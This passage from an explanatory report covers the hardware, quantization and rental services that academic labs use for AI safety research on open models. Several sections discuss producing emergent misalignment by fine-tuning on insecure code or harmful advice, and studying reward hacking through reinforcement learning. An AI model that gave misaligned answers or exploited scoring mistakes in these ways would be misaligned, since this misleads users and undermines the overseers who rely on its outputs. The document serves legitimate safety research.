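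The flaw also has to appear in the smaller model, or there will be nothing to compare. To produce emergent misalignment in the smaller model, researchers have to train it on harmful advice instead of insecure code.

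## Open models too large for one GPU, 2024 to 2026

A 70B model fits on a 48 GB card at 4 bits, but the leading open-weight models of 2026 have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, so they run much faster than dense models of the same size but need just as much memory.

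### Why mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through the same feed-forward matrices in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sets of these matrices, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical design. The larger model has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and a layer processes a token as follows:

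1. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a small matrix and gets a score s for each expert.
2. It keeps the four experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each of the four experts processes the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares.

output = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The other 124 experts do nothing for this token.

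As a result, only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. A GPU does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so it does about 10 billion operations per token instead of the 234 billion it would do if all the parameters were active.

The next token may need different experts, however, and every layer makes its own choice. If the router chose at random, the share of a layer's experts that a 100-token text used at least once would be:

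1 − (1 − 4 ÷ 128)¹⁰⁰ = 96%

Real routers do not choose experts at random, so the share may be lower for some texts. But nobody knows in advance which experts the router will choose for a text, so all of them have to be available.

### What Mistral Large 4 needs

The French company Mistral AI offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released its weights on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The router sends each token to four of 128 experts, and one further expert is always active. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones.

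| Precision | Weights | 80 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 27 |
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| Exactly 4 bits | 525 GB | 7 |
| Mistral's 4-bit file | 610 GB | 8 |

The last row comes from Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Most of the extra 85 GB probably consists of scaling constants. The file uses NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, which stores an 8-bit constant for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, or 591 GB. Such files usually also keep some parts of the model at higher precision. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, Nvidia stored most of the experts in NVFP4 but left the attention matrices at 16 bits. That model's 550 billion parameters take up 352 GB, or more than 5 bits each.

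Eight 80 GB cards would have only 30 GB left for hidden states and stored keys and values. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 cards instead. Eight A100s would have cost $152,000 at the 2024 prices given earlier, not including the server.

Other developers have compressed the model further. A 298 GB version uses about 2.3 bits per weight. Spider's Web reports that the model runs at about 15 tokens per second on an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. Lautier notes that no public measurements show how much quality these smaller files lose. Since 3-bit GPTQ made a 13B chat model's text much more toxic, a safety researcher should not assume that a 2-bit copy behaves like the original.

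Offloading works better for this model than its size suggests, because generating one token uses only about 52 billion weights. At the file's average precision, these occupy 30 GB and take about a second to copy at 32 GB per second. A dense model of the same total size would take 19 seconds per token. Processing many texts at once would use nearly all the experts, so nearly the whole model would have to be copied for each batch. Even so, a probing study with 10,000 statements of 30 tokens each, in batches of 8,192 tokens, would need only about 12 minutes of copying. Real software would be slower, and the computer would need more than 610 GB of ordinary memory.

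### Models released in 4 bits

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with their experts already in 4 bits. The format, MXFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling constant for every 32 weights, which makes 4.25 bits per weight. The size of the larger model is then:

- The experts have 114.7 billion weights and take up 60.9 GB.
- The other 2.1 billion weights take up 4.2 GB at 16 bits.
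- The total is 65.2 GB, close to the 60.8 GiB (65.3 GB) that OpenAI lists.

The model therefore fits on one 80 GB card, and gpt-oss-20b runs with 16 GB of memory.

OpenAI used the quantized experts during the later stages of training, when the models learned to reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests, rather than only rounding the weights of a finished model. This kind of training normally collects small updates in a more precise copy of the weights and rounds that copy whenever the model runs. Even if OpenAI published such a copy, it would differ from an ordinary unquantized original because training would have adjusted the weights to work well after rounding.

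A safety lab that tests gpt-oss-120b at 4 bits is testing the model that OpenAI released, so it does not have to check whether compression changed the model's refusals. But the lab cannot find out what the quantization did, because it does not have the weights from before rounding. Kaya's comparison of real rounding errors with artificial ones, for instance, needs those weights. Converting the released weights to 16 bits does not restore the lost detail, and it raises the memory needed to about 234 GB.

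The 8-bit version is the reference for some other models. On its *Mistral Small 4* page, Mistral AI recommends an 8-bit file for the best accuracy and warns that the 4-bit file does worse on long texts. A lab can compare the two files, but the comparison will not show whether the 8-bit file already differs from the model Mistral trained.

### What still fits on one card

Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares leading open models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from several benchmarks. The last two columns assume 4.5 bits per weight.

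| Model | Parameters, total and active | Index score | Weights | 80 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0T, 42B | 46 | 563 GB | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B, 40B | 45 | 424 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T, 104B | 44 | 1,575 GB | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B, 18B | 42 | 180 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B, 16B | 39 | 311 GB | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 1.05T, 49–52B | 38 | 591 GB | 8 |
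| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T, 49B | 36 | 900 GB | 12 |

None of these models fits on one card, but a lab with four 80 GB cards could run GLM-5.3-Flash at 4 bits with about 140 GB to spare. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use four GPUs for days at a time, although many of those were smaller cards. GLM-5.3-Flash scored only four points below the best open model and higher than three larger ones.

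A lab with one 80 GB GPU can run either a large mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits or a smaller dense model at 16 bits. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and takes about 67 GB at 4.5 bits each, though the launch command in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4* uses two GPUs to handle long texts and many users. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two of the models in the ETH Zürich study of emergent misalignment, need 54 GB and 62 GB at 16 bits.

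The Tom's Hardware comparison includes none of these models, so it does not show how many points they trail by. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored above o3-mini and close to o4-mini, two of the company's smaller closed models. Those results were more than a year old when Mistral released Large 4.

A mixture-of-experts model can still be a good choice for one GPU. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compared OpenAI's smaller open model with two dense models of 32 and 34 billion parameters on one H100. The OpenAI model generated text faster and used less energy and memory, although it took longer to produce its first token. It has about a third fewer parameters than the dense models, so its lower memory use is not due to the mixture-of-experts design.

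### Renting the training

A lab that cannot hold a large model can pay someone else to hold it. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched a service called Tinker for this in October 2025. The researcher writes the training program on an ordinary computer and sends batches of data to the company's machines, where the model runs. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists the main commands:

- `forward_backward` runs a batch through the model and computes the gradients.
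- `optim_step` updates the adapter.
- `sample` makes the model write text.
- `save_state` stores the current state of training.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. The base model stays frozen, so the company can use it for many customers' runs, and *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out that this spreads the cost. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker had added Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model. At 16 bits, its weights alone would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

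Tinker charges by the token. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, lists training Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026. If a lab repeated the experiment on insecure code with 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, one pass over the 3 million tokens would cost $1.32, and a grid of 50 such runs would cost $66. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting a GPU for models this small, but is better value for large mixture-of-experts models. His article appeared on the blog of Beam, a cloud company that also sells computing power.

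Academics can apply for free use. Research grants start at $5,000, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement. That amount would pay for more than 3,700 of these runs on the 8B model. Teaching grants provide $250 per student, and Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a language-processing course that received one. The company has a separate programme for safety research and updated its terms in August 2026.

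The researcher controls the data and the order of the training steps and can download the result, which is enough to make a model organism and prompt it. But none of the four commands returns hidden states, so probing the new model requires loading the adapter and its base model elsewhere. For a trillion-parameter model, that brings back the memory problem. Full fine-tuning is not possible either.

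The company running the service also chooses which models to offer and how to run them. Some model names in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* contain the label `sampling-nvfp4`, which suggests that those models generate text using 4-bit weights. If so, a researcher who measures how often such a model refuses is measuring a quantized copy. Hosts also withdraw models. Doubleword offered Inkling, Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter model, until 30 October 2026, then directed users to a different model, according to Doubleword's *Inkling* page. A researcher using Inkling there for an unfinished study would have had to find another host.

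### Reinforcement learning on a 4-bit model

The model organisms described earlier learned from finished examples. In reinforcement learning, a model instead writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so a lab studying how this training creates flaws, such as a habit of exploiting scoring mistakes, has to be able to do it too.

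A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times. It compares each answer's reward r with the average for that question:

advantage = (r − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in the others.

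In reinforcement learning, most of the training time goes into generating answers. QLoRA saves memory but slows this step, because the GPU has to look up every NF4 code in a table before it can use the weight. *QeRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, MIT and two other universities, replaced NF4 with NVFP4, which has faster software. For a 14B model on one H100, this reduced the weights from 29.6 GB to 10.6 GB. Training ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA, while QLoRA ran 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast.

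The researchers also added random noise to the model and reduced the noise as training went on. They argue that rounding errors and noise make the model's choice of tokens less predictable, so it generates more varied answers and finds good ones sooner. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 16 bits | 28.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
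| Full fine-tuning, 16 bits | 37.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 |
| LoRA, 16 bits | 35.7 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| LoRA on NVFP4 weights | 37.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| LoRA on NVFP4 weights with added noise | 36.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

Training on 4-bit weights clearly did little harm. The evidence that noise helps is weaker, because adding noise slightly lowered the 7B model's score, and about two thirds of the gain at 32B came from one test. The researchers showed that a 32B model can be trained this way on one H100, but they used eight for the models whose accuracy they reported. The same training would likely take much longer on one card.

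*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this failed on an H100 because the software converted the NVFP4 weights back to 16 bits on loading, so a 32B model took up about 64 GB again. Its conclusion that NVFP4 saves memory only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is too general. QeRL's own measurements came from an H100, and Nvidia describes running Nemotron 3 Ultra with 4-bit weights on chips of the H100's generation. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* page also says that A100s and H100s can use the format to save memory, though they run no faster than with 8-bit weights. The problem seems to lie in particular software, and using NF4 instead is a simple way around it. With NF4, a 32B model in *What Broke & Why* matched 16-bit LoRA on five benchmarks.

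A lab that plans to run its finished model at 4 bits may get better results by also training at 4 bits. In *QATFactory* (2026), an 8B Qwen3 model averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after 16-bit reinforcement learning, but 48.1% after the researchers rounded it to NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Training with the rounding in place gave 50.8%, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

Because the weights are on the lab's own GPU, researchers can choose the reward, save the model at any step and probe its hidden states as an unwanted behavior develops. But this setup is limited to models of up to 32B parameters, far smaller than the leading open models.

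### Public supercomputers

On a supercomputer, researchers can load a model too large for one GPU and read or change any of its weights or hidden states. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips with 96 GB of GPU memory each, and eight of them could hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits with about 158 GB to spare. However, research groups have to apply to use such a machine, and the time they are granted eventually runs out.

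The American programme NAIRR (National AI Research Resource) combines government supercomputers with resources donated by companies. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a workshop on what such a programme would need. Participants said that AI researchers often preferred their own small clusters, even though graduate students had to maintain them. Shared machines have queues, which is a problem before a conference deadline. Researchers also have to describe an experiment and its expected results in a proposal, which is difficult for exploratory work. Small universities had the most trouble, because they often had no one who knew how to apply. The workshop took place in May 2024, early in the NAIRR pilot, so some of this may have improved.

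The Swiss AI Initiative, led by ETH Zürich and EPFL, trained Apertus on the public Alps supercomputer. In 2025 it released 8B and 70B versions, along with the training code, data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can therefore trace a behaviour back to the text the model learned from, which they cannot do with gpt-oss or Mistral Large 4.

### Whether mid-sized models are enough

If researchers can answer most safety questions using mid-sized open models, a university loses little by being unable to run the largest ones. To study emergent misalignment, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built simpler model organisms that did not require a 32B model. Gil and Jha describe academic AI research as many well-defined projects that each need a small or medium amount of computing.

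Anthropic has long argued that some safety problems will appear only in the most capable models, and gives this as a reason for building them. Universities cannot fully study those models because developers offer them only through APIs, as Gil and Jha also point out.

Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in both closed and open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice causes it in open models small enough for a university to train, and its strength in open models had no clear link to their size. So a university does not need a frontier model to study the basic effect.

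After training on insecure code, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers many times more often than the 7B and 14B Qwen models did. Different training methods may explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot check this without the OpenAI models' weights.

Some questions also depend on what a model can do. OpenAI used its own training tools to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and its safety advisers concluded that the model still did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either. A lab therefore cannot use that model to study how a system with that level of capability behaves.

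Open models can also have dangerous abilities. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, a cybersecurity test, the Mistral Large 4 preview scored 82% and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 74%, the same as xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, but they declined some of the tasks, so these scores are a poor measure of their ability. On DeepsecBench-AA, another test in the same comparison, Astra led with 37%, and the best of the open models listed scored 26%. Researchers can study at least some advanced cyber abilities in open models, but the open models in this comparison need three or more 80 GB cards.

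The evidence supports using mid-sized models to develop methods and to find out how a flaw arises, but not to estimate how often a frontier model misbehaves or to rule out a behaviour that depends on greater ability. A lab can get some warning that a result will change with model size by repeating the experiment on several sizes from one model family. For example, the accuracy of introspection adapters rose so steeply with size that a result from the smallest Qwen3 model would have been a poor guide even to the 14B version.
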